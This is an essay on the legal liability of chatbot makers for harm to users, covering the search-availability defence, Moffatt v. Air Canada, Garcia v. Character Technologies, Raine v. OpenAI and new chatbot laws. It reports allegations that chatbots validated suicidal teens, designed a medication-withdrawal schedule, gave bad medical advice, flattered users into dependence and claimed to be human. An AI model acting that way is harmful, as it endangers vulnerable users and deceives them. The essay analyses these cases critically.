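The defamation cases involved harm to people the answers described, but a chat system can also harm its user by giving bad advice, encouraging a dangerous plan, or continuing the conversation when it should have urged the user to get help. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a July 2026 claim in which the pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In other cases, the advice may have been accurate, but the complaint is that the system should not have given it to that person.

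### The same information was a search away

A company facing such a claim might reply that the user could have found the same thing with a search engine. The argument runs as follows:

1. The harmful content was already available to anyone who searched for it.
2. If it was available, the chat system added nothing to the danger.
3. Whoever adds nothing to a danger is not responsible for the harm.
4. Therefore the company that runs the chat system is not responsible.

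The web has plenty of pages about extreme diets and drug doses, and forums where people encourage one another to do dangerous things, but it doesn't contain advice written for one particular person. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. A search engine could have found general information about reducing such medicines, but not a schedule designed for her.

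Someone can also be responsible for harm that would have happened without them. A barman who serves a very drunk customer can't excuse himself by saying that the bar next door would have served the customer too. Still, most people would blame a company less if its chat system made no difference, so the argument depends mainly on whether such a system does make a difference.

Search engines and chat systems both select information, so they differ least in this respect. A chat system does more than a search engine when it tailors the information to the user, as one allegedly did in the epilepsy case, and when it praises her plan and answers her doubts. People on forums may also encourage her, but the search engine only leads her to them.

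A chat system can talk to the same person repeatedly and learn about them in a way that a search engine can't easily match. Someone who tells a chat system every night for a month that she can't sleep, has stopped eating and sees no point in going on has given it information that a doctor would act on. A search engine may hold a revealing history of her queries, but it doesn't reply like someone who has heard all this before. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025), whose son died after using a chatbot, said chatbot memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". This knowledge affects responsibility. We would blame a pharmacist more for selling a risky medicine to a customer whose condition he knew about than for selling it to a stranger.

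The defence that users could find the advice elsewhere still has some force. If a chat system refuses to give dangerous advice to 1,000 people and 600 of them find it elsewhere, the refusal has kept it from only 400. Unlike a web page, a chat system can also ask a user in danger whether she is safe, refuse to help with a plan and suggest whom to call. And users can ignore what they read. In many places, a user's own carelessness reduces the damages she can claim but does not defeat her claim.

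### One click away at Air Canada

A small Canadian case tested whether users must check a chatbot's answer elsewhere before relying on it. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket. Its reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada ruled out the reduction after travel. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between that and the reduced fare.

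In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. This means that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was on its site. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another, or why they should trust the page the chatbot linked to more than the chatbot itself. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

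Air Canada also denied liability for information from its agents, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from using a similar defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously.

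The customer could have found the correct answer much more easily than through a web search, but that didn't help Air Canada. However, the chatbot was describing the company's own fares, which customers can expect an airline to get right. It is less clear that they could expect the same of ChatGPT. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms that it said protected it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The ruling supports the view that people may rely on a chatbot without checking, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a chatbot repeats harmful content that people could have found anyway.

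### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

More serious claims began with the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, some from television series. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to feel he was in love with one of them, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had supplied computing services and, she alleged, technology.

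In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to continue. For that ruling, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

The companies argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, but found that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, so the companies could raise the argument again.

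The companies also argued that the app was a service, not a product. This matters because in Florida a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected product liability claims about violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's taxi app was a product in a case where an injured person said the app had distracted a driver. Conway applied the same distinction, allowing Garcia to sue over defects in the app but not over the ideas it expressed.

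The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, a way to report problems and a filter for indecent content. Garcia also objected to the characters' human mannerisms. They stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. The distinction between design and expression is clear enough for an age check, but a character's human manner consists mostly of the words it produces, so another judge could reasonably call it either one.

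A duty to prevent someone's suicide usually comes from having custody of them, as a hospital has of a patient, and Conway accepted that the companies had no custody of Sewell. She found that they still had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. This reasoning might also apply to search companies, since search engines create some foreseeable risks too, but those companies control much less of what a user goes on to read.

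The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury therefore considered the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Raine and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became a "suicide coach" over several months. Courthouse News quotes their claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it kept validating whatever Adam expressed. They also allege that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

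OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both accounts could be true, because a system could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still encourage suicide in between. OpenAI had said, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations.

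In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in California, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. His order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) stopped further challenges to the complaints while the cases waited for a trial judge. More families have sued since. Lawyers filed four of the suits in San Francisco in October, including the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, which KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes. As of early December, no court seems to have decided whether OpenAI is responsible for Adam Raine's death.

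Similar claims are before other courts. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini encouraged his son to plan an attack and later to take his own life. In April Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he found too little overlap with the state cases to justify waiting for them. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

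### Why the families sue over design

The Raines' main claims are defective design and failure to warn. They bring each in two versions, only one of which requires proof of carelessness. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) includes the same four claims. None of the four is a claim that OpenAI published something harmful.

Section 230 is the obvious reason to avoid accusing a company of publishing, but the constitutional protection that publishers enjoy may be the main one. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI itself publishes the output. But if OpenAI is a publisher, it can claim the constitutional protection, and courts very rarely hold the publisher of a book responsible for what a reader does. Treating ChatGPT as a product avoids much of this problem. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) concludes that claims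 about AI are more likely to survive an early challenge the more closely they concern a system's design and safety features.

In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The comparison with search could matter to both tests. A user may not expect a product presented as a helpful assistant to be more dangerous than a list of links. A court weighing risks and benefits can ask whether a safer design was feasible, such as one that flattered users less or ended some conversations. Earlier versions of the product may provide evidence that one was. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* blame a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

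A failure-to-warn claim is simpler, but a family must show that a warning would have changed what happened. Conway noted that the claim fails if the user ignored the warnings provided or already knew the risk. Garcia argued that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known. *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking, based roughly on the rule that someone who takes on helping another person must do it with reasonable care. That claim is harder to make against a search engine, because a results page only offers things to read.

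Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis, especially to parents, that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent.

A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. Its preamble excludes information, so European courts may have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, as Conway did.

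### What each system could owe its users

Proposed duties look similar for both systems until one considers what each would have to do.

| Duty | Search engine | Chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Show a notice above results on a dangerous subject | Remind users that they are talking to a machine, including during long sessions |
| Crisis referral | Put a helpline above the results | Offer a helpline in the reply, and respond if the user rejects it |
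| Refusal | Remove harmful pages or rank them lower | Decline to help, even if the user rephrases the request or calls it fiction |
| Limits for minors | Filter the results | Check ages, give parents controls and rule out romantic role-play |

A search engine can meet most of these duties one query at a time, but a chat system has to meet them throughout a conversation, which is harder to do and to test. Refusing too readily can also do harm, because someone who finally admits to a chatbot that she is in despair may feel rejected if it gives her a phone number and ends the conversation.

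Some of these duties are already law. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires crisis referrals. Under that law, companies must regularly remind users they know are minors to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexual content from them. People injured by a violation can sue. The law defines these chatbots partly by their ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts customer service bots, so it would cover Character.AI but not the chatbot that misled Moffatt. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025.

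Since 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act has required search engines to reduce the risk that children come across content promoting suicide or self-harm. The regulator's codes also recommend that large search engines show crisis information when someone searches about suicide.

### Showing that the conversation made the difference

To answer the availability argument with evidence, one would need to estimate, for the same kind of person,

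added harm = P(harm | conversation) − P(harm | search)

The number of deaths among users can't show whether a chatbot contributed to any of them. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users matched that average, more than 100,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some people will also turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, which could raise the rate among users without the chatbot causing the increase. A chatbot might also prevent some deaths and contribute to others, so an average effect of zero wouldn't show that it was harmless to a particular person.

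In an individual case, the most useful evidence would be the order of events. If a user's search history shows that he read certain material months earlier and did nothing, and his chat records show that he formed a plan only after weeks of encouragement from the chatbot, that would suggest the chatbot influenced him. If he had already made the plan and the chatbot kept urging him to see a doctor, the records would support the company. Lawyers choose which cases to bring, so even convincing records can't show how common the problem is.

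Larger studies could compare the records of people who came to harm with those of similar people who didn't. Researchers can't ethically assign anyone to a chatbot they expect to be harmful, but they could randomly assign users to two versions that both seem safe. For example, if one version referred people to help sooner, they could compare how many users of each contacted a helpline. They could also test whether a system responds as well to a worrying message after 200 turns as at the start. The short experiments on sycophancy make harm from long conversations plausible, but most of their participants weren't in crisis. Companies hold most of the records that better studies would need, and if the California cases go ahead, the families' lawyers will be able to demand some of them.
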